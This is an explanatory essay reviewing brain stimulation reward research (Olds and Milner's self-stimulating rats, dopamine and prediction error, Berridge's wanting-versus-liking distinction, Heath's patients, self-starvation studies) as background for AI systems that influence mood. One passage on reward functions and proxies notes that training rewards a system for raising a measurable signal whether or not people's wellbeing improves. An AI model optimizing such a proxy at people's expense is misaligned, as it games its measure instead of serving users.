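# Lessons from brain stimulation research for AI that optimizes human mood

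## Stimulating the reward circuit: the basic facts

Brain stimulation research studies what animals and people do, and what people report feeling, when an electric current activates part of the brain. Much of it concerns the reward circuit, the connected brain regions that make animals and people seek things and learn to seek them again. Many of these regions use the chemical messenger dopamine. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University found that a rat would press a lever to send current into its own brain, which researchers call self-stimulation. Surgeons have since implanted electrodes in human patients to treat movement disorders and, experimentally, depression and addiction.

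This research is relevant to AI because some AI systems now learn from people's reactions and can change how people feel. But electrodes and chatbots affect the brain by very different routes, so findings about one don't automatically apply to the other.

### A misplaced electrode

Milner writes in an autobiographical chapter, *Peter M. Milner*, that Olds arrived at McGill with no experience of animals or brains. Milner, an engineer turned graduate student, taught him to implant electrodes. Olds aimed at the reticular activating system, a brainstem network involved in arousal. Milner and a fellow student, Seth Sharpless, had already stimulated that network in rats, hoping to steer them through a maze. Almost all the rats had avoided the places where the current came on.

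Olds put a rat in a large box with corners labelled A to D and gave its brain a mild shock whenever it went to corner A. The rat kept going back. In a 1956 account that Thompson (1999) quotes in *James Olds*, Olds admitted that he first thought it was returning out of curiosity. The next day he drew the rat to corner B within five minutes by giving it a shock for each step in that direction.

Milner was sceptical. He said he would believe it if the rat would work for the current in a Skinner box, a small chamber in which an animal presses a lever to get a reward. The department did not own one, so he built one. After two to five minutes of learning, the first animal in the box stimulated itself about once every five seconds. When the experimenter switched off the current half an hour later, the animal pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. With the current back on, one free shock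 was enough to start it pressing again.

Milner then tried the coordinates Olds had given him and could not repeat the effect. An X-ray of the first rat's head showed that the electrode had missed its target and that its tip lay somewhere near the septal area, towards the front of the brain. Milner guessed that the dental cement had not set when Olds bent the wires back. McGill University's *Remembering Peter M. Milner (1919–2018)* gives the site as the lateral septal area, but the evidence is not that exact, because infection had ruined the brain for autopsy.

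In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, published in December 1954, Olds and Milner compared rats' lever pressing with and without current. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the method. Over two days, each rat had three hours in which the lever delivered current and 30 minutes in which it did nothing. The experimenters measured the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. If the share was higher with current than without, they classed the site as rewarding; if lower, as punishing. Rats with septal electrodes scored 75 to 92% with current and 6 to 21% without, according to the school revision notes in SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*.

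That gap is large, but a rat that pressed once in half a minute got the same score as one that pressed thirty times. The percentages therefore show that the rats sought the current, but give little idea of how hard they worked for it.

### Mapping the rat brain

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) counted how often rats pressed a pedal each hour. He deliberately placed the pedal where a rat tended to step on it whenever it looked out of the box's only opening, because an experimenter can only detect avoidance if the animal would otherwise press fairly often. Without current, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With rewarding current, they pressed 200 or more times in the first hour. With punishing current, they pressed two or three times in the whole test.

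In one early experiment, Olds placed 76 electrodes in the midbrain and forebrain of rats, trying to sample sites at random. The rats sought stimulation at 36 sites and avoided it at 11. Stimulation at the other 29 had no motivational effect.

Later mapping found a smaller share of rewarding points than these figures, which are sometimes taken to mean that half the brain is rewarding. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, a later essay by Olds for general readers, reports that a quarter to a third of the points tested were rewarding and about one in twelve was clearly aversive. The two counts may differ because of where the electrodes were placed or how strict the criterion was, but in both, rewarding points outnumber aversive ones by three or four to one.

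The rate of pressing depended heavily on the electrode's location. Olds recorded up to 7,000 presses an hour from one part of the midbrain, often around 5,000 from the rear of the hypothalamus (a region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, thirst and sex), and only about 200 from the front of the forebrain. Milner warned against treating such rates as a scale of how rewarding each site is, because above a certain current rats press more slowly, yet they still choose the stronger current when they can have either.

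Other psychologists suspected that the current merely excited the animals, and that an excited rat in a small box will press a big pedal whether or not it wants the current. Olds responded by having hungry rats run a maze for brain stimulation. They took over 100 seconds on their very first run, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the first runs of the second, third and fourth days. They had not yet received any current on those days, so they must have remembered where it was and gone to get it.

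None of these experiments measured pleasure; "pleasure centre" was an interpretation of the results. In March 1954, before the scientific paper existed, the *Montreal Star* announced the discovery of a brain "Pleasure Area" across its front page. Olds and Milner thought parts of the story were overblown and wrote to the newspaper to say so, although Olds titled a magazine article "Pleasure Centers in the Brain" two years later. The interpretation came easily at the time because, as Norgren (2015) explains in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, psychologists took reinforcement to mean reward and reward to mean pleasure.

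Shizgal's review *Brain Stimulation Reward* distinguishes enjoying something from repeating it. People tend to repeat what they enjoy, but an animal does not necessarily enjoy whatever it repeats. The word "centre" is also misleading, because stimulation is rewarding at sites from the olfactory bulbs at the front of the brain to the brainstem at the back.

### The circuit and dopamine

The best-studied rewarding sites lie along the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs between the forebrain and the midbrain through the hypothalamus. The ventral tegmental area, at the midbrain end, contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons. These send fibres forward to the nucleus accumbens, at the base of the forebrain, and to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. According to *Neurobiological Consequences of High-Fat High-Sugar Diets on the Mesocorticolimbic System*, the accumbens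 turns motivational signals into behaviour, while the prefrontal cortex handles decisions and self-control. Other dopamine fibres run to the amygdala and hippocampus, which process emotion and memory.

The reward circuit has no agreed boundary. Dopamine fibres reach the entire human cortex, as *Brain activations associated with anticipation and delivery of monetary reward* notes, and neurons that respond to reward are found in many parts of the brain.

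Dopamine matters to self-stimulation. Rats work harder for the current when a treatment strengthens dopamine signalling and less hard when one weakens it. Rats genetically modified so that light directly activates their dopamine neurons will also work for flashes of light. Shizgal notes that the usual electrode currents hardly excite dopamine fibres and more likely excite other neurons, which then activate the dopamine neurons.

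As for what dopamine does, the leading account since the 1990s is that short bursts of it signal a reward prediction error, which *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* defines as the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted:

prediction error = reward received − reward predicted

When a reward is better than expected, the error is positive and the animal raises its estimate of whatever led to it, but a fully expected reward gives an error of zero and leaves the estimate unchanged. On this account, an electrode produces the dopamine burst without any reward, so the brain raises the value of pressing the lever as if an unexpected reward had followed. Shizgal calls the rat the victim of a "hallucination of value".

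He also describes a difficulty with this account. If every burst counted as a new surprise, the value of pressing would rise to its maximum for weak and strong currents alike, and experienced rats would stop preferring one to the other. But they keep choosing the stronger current. The theory can still hold if the brain learns to predict the stimulation and cancels the prediction error, which is possible when the current reaches dopamine cells indirectly.

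Dopamine's role also seems to extend beyond reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value to the animal. Dopamine can fairly be described as the chemical that helps the brain learn what to expect and what to pursue, but not as "the pleasure chemical". Tests reviewed in *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* suggest that sensory pleasure neither requires dopamine nor follows from it.

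### Deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is a treatment in which implanted electrodes deliver electrical pulses to a chosen part of the brain. The surgeon inserts a thin lead with several metal contacts near its tip and connects it under the skin to a battery-powered pulse generator. A clinician then programs the generator from outside the body, and can change:

- the contact or contacts in use, which decide where the current enters the brain
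- the amplitude, in volts or milliamperes, which sets how strong each pulse is and how far it spreads
- the frequency, in pulses per second (hertz)
- the pulse width, in microseconds, which is how long each pulse lasts

Doctors use DBS mainly for movement disorders. In Parkinson's disease, they usually target the subthalamic nucleus or part of the globus pallidus, two structures that help control movement. *Deep brain stimulation for dystonia treatment in cerebral palsy* covers the use of DBS for dystonia, in which muscles contract involuntarily. Researchers have also tried DBS for addiction and for depression that other treatments fail to relieve.

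The hospital team in *Stimulation settings in subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation for parkinson's disease* started patients on 60-microsecond pulses at 130 hertz, using the contact that had worked best during surgery. At those settings, current flows for less than 8 milliseconds of every second. The patients then went home, and an outside rehabilitation centre adjusted amplitude and medication over several weeks. At three months, the hospital team retested the contacts.

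Stimulation settings are less settled for depression. The studies in *Has Deep Brain Stimulation Shown Its Full Potential in Treatment-Resistant Depression?* also mostly used 130 hertz, but their pulse widths ranged from 30 to 450 microseconds, and few explained their choice of frequency. The settings can affect mood as well as symptoms. *Rewiring reward in addiction* lists patients whose doctors changed the stimulation because of hypomania, a state milder than full mania in which mood and energy rise abnormally and judgment is impaired.

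In Olds's self-stimulation experiments, rats got current only when they pressed a lever, so the current could reinforce pressing, but DBS as doctors normally use it delivers pulses continuously, whatever the patient does. Many patients can adjust the amplitude with a handheld controller, the closest equivalent to the rats' lever, within limits that the clinician sets.

Most DBS is "open-loop," meaning that apart from those small adjustments, the settings stay much the same between clinic visits, even though symptoms can change within hours. In closed-loop stimulation, or adaptive DBS, the device automatically adjusts the stimulation in response to measured brain activity. A device that only records brain activity is not closed-loop, as *Advanced Therapeutics in Parkinson's Disease* makes clear.

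In Parkinson's disease, the usual signal for adjusting stimulation is the beta rhythm, electrical activity at 13 to 30 hertz in the subthalamic nucleus. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports that beta activity correlates with patients' difficulty in moving, so a device can raise the stimulation amplitude when beta is strong and lower it when beta is weak.

The clinical evidence on commercial devices is promising but limited. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight patients rated their symptoms at home during two weeks of continuous and two weeks of adaptive stimulation. Overall well-being across the group improved with adaptive stimulation, the improvement in movement fell just short of statistical significance, and six of the eight chose to stay on the adaptive setting. The patients knew which setting they were on, so expectation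 may account for some of these results. The clinicians also had trouble choosing a signal and setting thresholds for it, and electrical artifacts sometimes made the device adjust wrongly.

### Reward functions and proxies

An adaptive stimulator of this sort follows a rule that people wrote, whereas a learning system works out its own rule by training to maximize a numerical score, called a reward function. The system tries an action, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that earned more, much as a rat's prediction errors shift it towards the lever. (Neuroscientists took the prediction-error account partly from machine learning, which explains the resemblance.) The designers choose the score, which has to be something a computer can measure. They often care about something no sensor can measure, such as whether a patient is well or whether a reader found an article worthwhile,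 so they use a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for it. The beta rhythm is a proxy for difficulty in moving, and a click is a proxy for interest. A proxy is useful as long as it rises and falls with the thing it stands for, but training rewards the system for raising the signal whether or not the thing itself improves.

Three kinds of system can use a score like this to influence how people feel. Self-adjusting brain stimulators act directly on neural tissue, guided by brain signals or the patient's ratings. Recommender systems, which pick the next video or post, act only through what a person sees and hears, and they learn from clicks, viewing time and similar data. Chatbots act through conversation, and developers train many of them partly on people's judgments of which reply is better.

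## Wanting and liking: whether the electrodes gave pleasure

Olds's rats sought the current, but his experiments didn't show whether they enjoyed it. Since 1989 Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, has argued that seeking and enjoying depend on partly separate brain systems, and that the electrodes may have made the rats seek the current without enjoying it. There is good evidence for this separation in rats, but the evidence that it explains the famous human cases is much weaker than popular accounts suggest.

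### Measuring wanting and liking

Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, divide reward into liking, wanting and learning. Liking is the pleasure a person feels when they get a reward. Wanting is the pull to seek or repeat it, whether or not they enjoy it. Learning covers the associations and predictions that past rewards leave behind, such as a rat's knowledge that the lever brings current. In daily life the three usually occur together. A child who has tasted chocolate likes it, wants more and remembers which cupboard it came from, so anyone who measures only one can easily mistake it for another.

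Wanting has a narrower sense here than in ordinary speech, where someone can want to finish a degree because they have thought about what it will bring them. Berridge studies what he calls "incentive salience", which makes a thing, or a cue for it, attract attention and seem worth pursuing, with no forethought needed. He holds that this kind of wanting and the basic reaction of liking can both occur without the person noticing, and he puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks when he means these underlying processes.

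Other researchers define their terms differently. Berridge (2003) explains in *Pleasures of the brain* that Edmund Rolls counts as a reward anything an animal will work for, and defines emotions as the states that rewards and punishments produce. On that definition, a rat that works for current is in a positive emotional state, and no further test is needed. Jaak Panksepp took nearly the opposite view, that positive emotion is always a conscious feeling.

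The simplest way to measure liking is to ask people to rate how pleasant something is, such as a drink. But a rating captures only what they notice and can put into words, and it depends on what they compare the drink to. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) point out in *Pleasure systems in the brain* that someone who has been through childbirth may rate the same pain differently from someone who has not.

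Lever pressing reflects both wanting and what the animal has learned about the lever. It is a poor measure of pleasure because animals also work to get rid of something unpleasant, and pressing for relief can look the same as pressing for pleasure.

Berridge's laboratory measures liking in animals by filming their faces. Newborn babies relax their faces and lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Apes, monkeys and rats react similarly. The experimenter runs a solution into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube, then counts the tongue movements and gapes on the video. The rat does not have to find the solution or decide to drink it, so the measurement largely excludes wanting.

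A later book chapter, also called *Pleasures of the brain*, gives a reason to think the tongue movements are more than a reflex to sugar. Rats normally gape at water saltier than the sea, but when researchers deplete them of sodium, the rats respond to the same solution with the tongue movements they usually make to sweet things. The reaction depends on the taste's value to the animal at that moment.

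Drugs can also raise liking reactions. Berridge describes an experiment by Susana Peciña in which morphine injected into a small part of the nucleus accumbens made rats react more positively to a bittersweet taste. The measure can therefore detect an increase in liking. Berridge accepts that it is an open question whether the rat consciously feels anything as it licks its lips.

### Eating more without liking food more

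Rewarding current in the lateral hypothalamus often makes rats eat. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every rat that ate during stimulation also stimulated itself at high rates. Some researchers concluded that the current made food more enjoyable.

In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested whether hypothalamic stimulation made food more enjoyable by scoring rats' facial reactions to sweet tastes. The current did not increase liking reactions, even in rats that ate avidly during the stimulation, so it had made them want food without making them like it more. If anything, their aversive reactions increased.

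This is strong evidence against the idea that stimulated rats eat because food tastes better to them. It is weaker evidence about whether the current feels good, since a rat might enjoy the current and find sugar no sweeter than before. Shizgal, for example, proposed in 1999 that hypothalamic stimulation produces a signal of value that becomes conscious pleasure when the individual attends to it. Berridge acknowledges this limitation, so he turns to human patients, who can describe what they feel.

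### Changing dopamine

In the 1980s Berridge believed, like most of his field, that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, drugs and sex. The psychologist Roy Wise gave the best-known statement of this view, which fitted the fact that animals stop seeking rewards when drugs block their dopamine. Berridge expected the same drugs to weaken rats' facial reactions to sweetness. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recount in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that, to his surprise, the reactions did not change.

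Berridge and his colleagues then used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99% of the dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, a larger region next to it. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, yet they showed normal liking reactions when a sweet solution reached their mouths. These reactions could still change. The rats gaped at the sweet taste after being trained to dislike it, and a drug that does not act on dopamine increased their liking of a different sweet taste.

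Raising dopamine also doesn't change liking, but it increases wanting, so rats pursue and eat more food. They may even pursue something painful. The BBC's *The science of addiction* (2020) describes an experiment by Berridge in which a small metal stick attached to the cage gave a minor shock. Normal rats touched it once or twice and then stayed away, but rats whose dopamine system he had activated kept coming back to sniff and touch it. *Wanting what hurts* (2025) found that stimulating central amygdala neurons that have one type of dopamine receptor is enough to create this kind of attraction.

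Experiments on people suggest the same. When researchers lower people's dopamine with drugs or a special diet, the participants report less desire for more of a food or drug but rate it as equally pleasant. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal pleasantness ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them.

### The dispute over dopamine

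Wise's pleasure hypothesis has lost most of its support, partly because it fits addiction badly. Repeated use of drugs such as cocaine and amphetamine can make the dopamine system more reactive for months or years. If dopamine were pleasure, long-term users would enjoy the drug more and need less of it, but they don't. Robinson and Berridge write that affective neuroscientists "have mostly moved on". They are parties to the dispute, though, and they concede that some prominent addiction researchers still write as if a loss of dopamine dulled pleasure.

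Reward prediction error, the main rival to Berridge's account today, has good experimental support. Once a rat has learned that one cue predicts a reward, it normally learns nothing about a second cue that appears alongside the first, because the reward is no longer a surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons. These rats did learn about the second cue, as the theory predicts if an artificial burst of dopamine activity can stand in for a surprise.

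Other results are harder to reconcile with it. Berridge and Kringelbach noted in 2008 that mice unable to make dopamine still learn about rewards in several kinds of test.

Animals also differ in how they respond to a cue for food. "Sign-trackers" approach the cue itself, while "goal-trackers" go to where the food will arrive. Both learn that the cue predicts food, but according to *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026), the dopamine response shifts from the food to the cue only in sign-trackers, and blocking dopamine disrupts the learning of sign-tracking but not of goal-tracking. One would expect this difference if dopamine makes cues attractive, but not if it only carries predictions.

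In a newer proposal, retrospective learning, the brain works backwards from a reward to whatever came before it. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reported in 2026 that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. The amount learned per reward grows in proportion to the gap, so the total learned over a fixed period does not depend on the number of rewards. In standard prediction-error models, by contrast, more pairings of cue and reward in the same period produce more learning.

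Qian and colleagues found that an animal's response to a cue fades faster when extra rewards arrive unannounced than when another cue announces them. They took this as evidence for prediction-error learning and against retrospective learning. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as alike, which would protect the original association whenever either cue precedes the reward.

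Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably in transition, and that researchers will either greatly improve the standard prediction-error model or abandon it. The outcome has limited bearing on whether the electrodes gave pleasure. An animal will keep pressing the lever if the current imitates a pleasant surprise or if it makes the lever attractive, and neither explanation requires the current to feel good.

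It is unclear how far Berridge's distinction applies beyond electrodes and drugs. Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), accepts that manipulating dopamine can separate wanting from liking, but argues that wanting normally depends on a stimulus's reward value. He says the exceptions mostly involve artificial interference with dopamine, including by addictive stimulants. If he is right, experiments on stimulated rats are a poor guide to how people respond to ordinary sights, sounds and meals.

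Berridge's incentive-sensitization theory may not explain even all addictions. Some researchers argue that opioid use does not need the dopamine systems on which the theory depends. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue that it can, but recognize that this is controversial.

### What Heath's patients reported

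Rats can't report what the current feels like, but the patients of Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, could. From 1950 he implanted electrodes in dozens of people, usually aiming for the septal area, where the first self-stimulating rat's electrode had probably ended up. He later acknowledged that the tips were just as often in the nucleus accumbens or other nearby structures.

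Heath's 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two patients who could stimulate their own brains. Its main finding is that patients will stimulate themselves at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". Heath, who did the most to promote the idea of pleasure electrodes, had therefore already warned against treating frequent self-stimulation as evidence of pleasure.

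Delgado's *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969) describes two patients with self-stimulators who are probably the same pair. One, a man with narcolepsy, carried a stimulator that counted his presses over seventeen weeks. He used the septal button most. It made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and often felt impatient and anxious. Pressing also greatly relieved his narcolepsy. He may have pressed because he enjoyed the feeling, because he was chasing a climax, or because it kept him awake, and we can't tell which from the number of presses. Ruling out pleasure would not establish Berridge's explanation, incentive salience, because he might have been pressing to relieve his sleepiness.

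Heath's most famous patient is B-19, a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression, whose brain he stimulated in 1970 to try to make him heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes from the paper Heath published about him in 1972. For limited periods B-19 had a push-button device that could stimulate several brain regions, and he soon used it mainly on the septal region. He pressed 1,500 and 900 times on two occasions, and 1,200 times in a three-hour session, an average of 400 presses an hour. Olds's fastest rats pressed more than ten times as often.

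Heath wrote that B-19 "reported feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth (good will)", as well as sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate. Each time the staff took the device away, he protested and pleaded to press just a few more times.

### Did B-19 want without liking?

Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that the current gave B-19 much pleasure. They point out that Heath never quotes him as saying it felt nice. The current aroused him but did not bring him to orgasm or take the place of sex. It made him want sex more, just as it made him want to press the button more.

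Berridge also suggests that pure wanting would make people, places and the button itself suddenly seem more attractive, and that the person might say "I feel good" for lack of a better description. On this reading, Heath inferred pleasure from the repeated button pressing, as Olds had done with his rats. Berridge gives the same interpretation of a later case, in which a woman stimulated herself at home throughout the day.

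This would explain both the pressing and the protests, but as an account of what B-19 felt, it depends heavily on what old case notes leave out. Scientific American quotes Heath as writing that B-19 *reported* feelings of pleasure. Berridge's paraphrase has the stimulation "cause" those feelings and omits the reporting, which makes the sentence look more like Heath's own inference. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) also refers to "subjectively reported and behaviorally observed states of pleasure, euphoria" and relaxation. If these papers are accurate, B-19 did tell his doctors that he felt pleasure. The papers don't include his own words, and psychiatrists often summarize what a patient tells them.

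Patients' failure to describe the feeling in detail is not good evidence that they felt no pleasure, either. In a 1996 book, Heath recalled that patients only repeated "I just feel good", even when he pressed them for details. He added that most people would struggle to describe pleasure in any other way.

If liking can occur without awareness, as Berridge's own theory holds, we cannot infer from a patient's silence that liking was absent. Berridge gets round this in rats by scoring their facial expressions, but he had no such scores for B-19. Heath did film his patients. The Scientific American article's author asked Tulane in 2005 for permission to see the films but did not get it.

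Heath's claims of pleasure are also suspect. He was trying to show that septal stimulation could change a man's sexuality, and Valenstein, Berridge's partner in the 1991 experiment, accused him of lacking controls and of reading what he wanted into the data. But Berridge takes the press counts, the protests and the absence of orgasm from the same unreliable source.

Popular versions of the story leave out these uncertainties. The BBC article states that B-19 "didn't seem to enjoy the experience at all" and that Heath found this odd, although Heath had published the opposite. Berridge was more careful in 2003. He asked what one can conclude from "such murky accounts" and answered, "Not much, I think." He accepted that brain stimulation might sometimes cause real pleasure, but argued that intense pleasure does not seem to be the usual result, even in people who eagerly press for stimulation.

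### Patients who did report pleasure

Delgado summarizes the best evidence on how often electrodes produce pleasure, which comes from a series of 65 patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease. Their doctors tested 643 contacts, mainly in the front part of the brain.

| Response to stimulation | Contacts |
|---|---|
| Relaxed and at ease, sometimes a little sleepy | 360 |
| In a good mood, often smiling, sometimes wanting more | 31 |
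| Euphoric beyond normal limits, laughing out loud, wanting more | 8 |
| Pleasure on some occasions, displeasure on others | 38 |
| "Orgasm", followed by complete satisfaction | 3 |
| Anxiety, sadness, fear or other unpleasant reactions | about 200 |

Most of the positive responses were mild, and only 8 contacts, just over 1%, produced unmistakable euphoria. At the three "orgasm" contacts, patients enjoyed the stimulation and then wanted no more of it for some time. If they had controlled the stimulation with a button, some of the most satisfying sites in the series might have had some of the lowest press counts.

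Delgado's patients spoke of pleasure more readily than Heath's. An 11-year-old boy with epilepsy had been silent for five minutes when stimulation of one contact made him exclaim "I like those" and tell the interviewer to keep him there longer if he wanted. He made similar remarks after eight of the sixteen stimulations of that contact, and none during 22 minutes of stimulation elsewhere. A 36-year-old woman giggled and said that she enjoyed the sensation "very much". The British Psychological Society describes a more recent patient who felt bliss when doctors stimulated the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the temporal lobe.

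These electrodes were in the temporal lobes and the insula, and the patients did not control the current. The results show that brain stimulation can feel very good, but not that stimulation through Heath's septal electrodes did. More relevant evidence comes from a later patient who reported maximum happiness at 4 volts. That patient's electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, where many of Heath's had ended up.

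### What repeated pressing shows

How often someone returns to a stimulus does not show how much they enjoy it. They may return often to one that gives great pleasure, mild pleasure, relief or no pleasure at all, so enjoyment has to be measured separately. This claim is narrower than the popular one that B-19 felt no pleasure, and it does not depend on his case.

Some of the clearest human evidence comes from a drug experiment without electrodes, described by Robinson and Berridge. Cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, one button delivered saline and the other a dose of cocaine too small to produce any pleasure, arousal or detectable change in the heart and circulation. The users insisted that both buttons delivered a placebo, and often that they had sampled the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

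## Compulsion: when stimulation overrides other needs

Compulsion is continued pursuit of something despite serious harm or loss, often against the person's own wish to stop. A high rate of use doesn't show compulsion, whether the user is a person on social media or a rat in a laboratory. Some of Olds's rats pressed a lever five thousand times an hour or more, and popular accounts often present them as addicts, but a rat alone in a small box gives up almost nothing by pressing a lever. To find out whether stimulation can override other needs, experimenters had to make the animals choose between the two.

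### Preference, habit and dependence

A person with a strong preference spends a lot of time or money on something but gives it up if it becomes expensive enough. A habit is an action that a familiar setting triggers with little thought, like reaching for the light switch during a power cut. Most people can drop a habit once it starts to cause them problems. Physical dependence means that the body has adapted to a drug and reacts badly when the supply stops. A patient who takes morphine for weeks after an operation may sweat and shiver after stopping but have no urge to take more.

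Compulsion can occur together with any of these, so researchers need tests that separate them. One test is to require more work for each burst of current, such as fifty presses instead of one. If the animal's use drops sharply, it had a preference, however strong that preference looked when one press was enough. If use holds up, the result is harder to interpret, because hungry animals also keep working for food when it takes almost any amount of effort, and their eating isn't considered compulsive.

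Tests that use punishment come closer to the definition of compulsion. The experimenter adds a shock and watches whether the animal carries on. What the result shows depends on the size of the shock, since an animal that accepts a small pain for a large reward may just be making a good trade. In people, the most telling evidence is that they have tried to stop and failed. Researchers can't find that out about a rat, so "compulsive" means less when neuroscientists apply it to rodents than when a doctor applies it to a patient.

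Habit and physical dependence are poor explanations of self-stimulation in rats. Shizgal points out that animals typically stop pressing soon after the current is turned off, and Milner's first rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A strong habit would probably have kept it pressing for longer, and an animal in withdrawal would be unlikely to fall asleep.

### Do rats press until they die?

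Olds tested rats' endurance by giving them a lever for 48 hours without a break. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, or over 50,000 times in total. It then slept, woke up and went back to pressing at the same rate, whereas the popular claim is that a rat with an electrode in its "pleasure centre" will press until it dies of exhaustion or hunger.

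Rats with electrodes farther forward in the brain slowed down much sooner. One rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the lever for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the lever all day. Olds took this as a sign of satiation, which he did not see in the hypothalamic rats. Those rats kept pressing for as long as they physically could, though they did stop to sleep.

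The idea that rats starve themselves for brain stimulation comes largely from an experiment that Routtenberg and Lindy published in 1965. Their rats could get food only during a brief session each day, when they could also press a lever for brain stimulation. Ten had electrodes aimed at the medial forebrain bundle, the tract with the best-studied rewarding sites. Six of them mostly ignored the food, spent the session stimulating themselves and failed to maintain their weight. The other four maintained theirs, as did every rat with a septal electrode.

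To examine why this happens, Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, gave 16 rats water for only half an hour a day and trained them to press a lever for it. For the next four days, a second lever on the opposite wall delivered current. Eight rats pressed for water less than half as often as before and did not recover over the four days. After a two-week rest, Rossi and Stutz repeated the test with food, and the same eight neglected that too.

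One possible explanation was that the current suppressed hunger and thirst. To test this, Rossi and Stutz recorded on tape when each rat stimulated itself, then played the same pattern of stimulation back into its brain while only the food or water lever worked. The rats pressed for food and water about as much as they had without current, so the current had not suppressed their hunger or thirst. Rossi and Stutz concluded that the rats had preferred a very strong, immediate reward.

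These conditions were close to the most favourable for self-neglect. The experimenters had set each rat's current at the level that produced the fastest pressing. Seven of the eight rats that neglected food and water had electrodes directly in the medial forebrain bundle, and the eighth had one in the ventral tegmental area. The other eight rats had electrodes elsewhere and had pressed more slowly from the start. With weaker current, even rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus will press for water when they are thirsty.

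The schedule was also harsh, because a rat that spent the session pressing missed its only meal of the day. Valenstein and Beer (1964) removed that conflict by letting rats stimulate themselves around the clock for weeks, with food and water always available. The rats pressed heavily, but they also ate, drank and slept, and they did not waste away.

Rats can starve themselves without an electrode when they have food for only an hour a day and free use of a running wheel (Boakes, 2007, *Self-Starvation in the Rat*). In the first systematic study of this effect, which Routtenberg also co-wrote, all ten rats lost weight steadily, and the experimenters had to remove them within two weeks. Such rats may run 11 kilometres a day, and they eat less than rats without a wheel although they need more food.

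The feeding schedule is part of the problem. Rats normally eat at night, and if food comes only in the middle of the day, they can take up to two weeks to learn to eat enough, even without a wheel. Boakes's laboratory found that small changes protect the animals. Six of eight rats fed dry food lost so much weight that the experimenters removed them from the experiment, but none of the eight fed wet mash did, although they ran just as much.

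The feeding schedule can't fully explain the effect of the electrodes. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats with septal electrodes maintained their weight on the same schedule, and Rossi and Stutz waited until each animal's weight was stable before letting it choose between food and stimulation. But weight loss under restricted feeding doesn't by itself show that a reward has overridden an animal's other needs.

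The electrode experiments therefore support only the claim that, with strong current at certain sites, some rats will repeatedly miss their only chance to eat that day. None of Rossi and Stutz's rats starved to death. The popular story that rats starve themselves for stimulation may partly come from drug research. When Bozarth and Wise (1985) gave rats unlimited access to intravenous drugs for 30 days, 90% of those on cocaine and 36% of those on heroin died. Those drugs are toxic in large amounts, so the deaths don't show what a rewarding current would do.

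### What rats will pay for current

Olds also measured how much pain rats would accept. He put a lever at each end of a box with an electrified grid between them. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever and then had to cross the grid to get three more at the other. Olds raised the foot shock until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats crossing for brain stimulation withstood far stronger shocks than rats crossing for food after 24 hours without it. He estimated that the drive for stimulation was in some cases at least twice as strong as the hunger.

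Other rats have galloped uphill and jumped hurdles to reach a lever. These results show that rats can value the current highly, but they don't show compulsion, because the shock eventually stopped every rat on Olds's grid. The comparison with food also depends on how hungry the rats seeking food were, and a day without food is well short of starvation.

Rats do not always put stimulation ahead of food. Hursh and Natelson (1981) let rats press one lever for food and another for current, then raised the number of presses required for each. When few presses were required, the rats took a lot of current. As the requirement rose, they cut back sharply on current but kept their food intake nearly constant. In economic terms, demand was elastic for current and inelastic for food, so by this test food was the more essential of the two.

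The rats that skipped their meals for current didn't have to work as hard for it, so their behavior doesn't necessarily contradict this. In those self-starvation experiments, a single press delivered a strong burst of current, and the rats were never tested with a higher work requirement.

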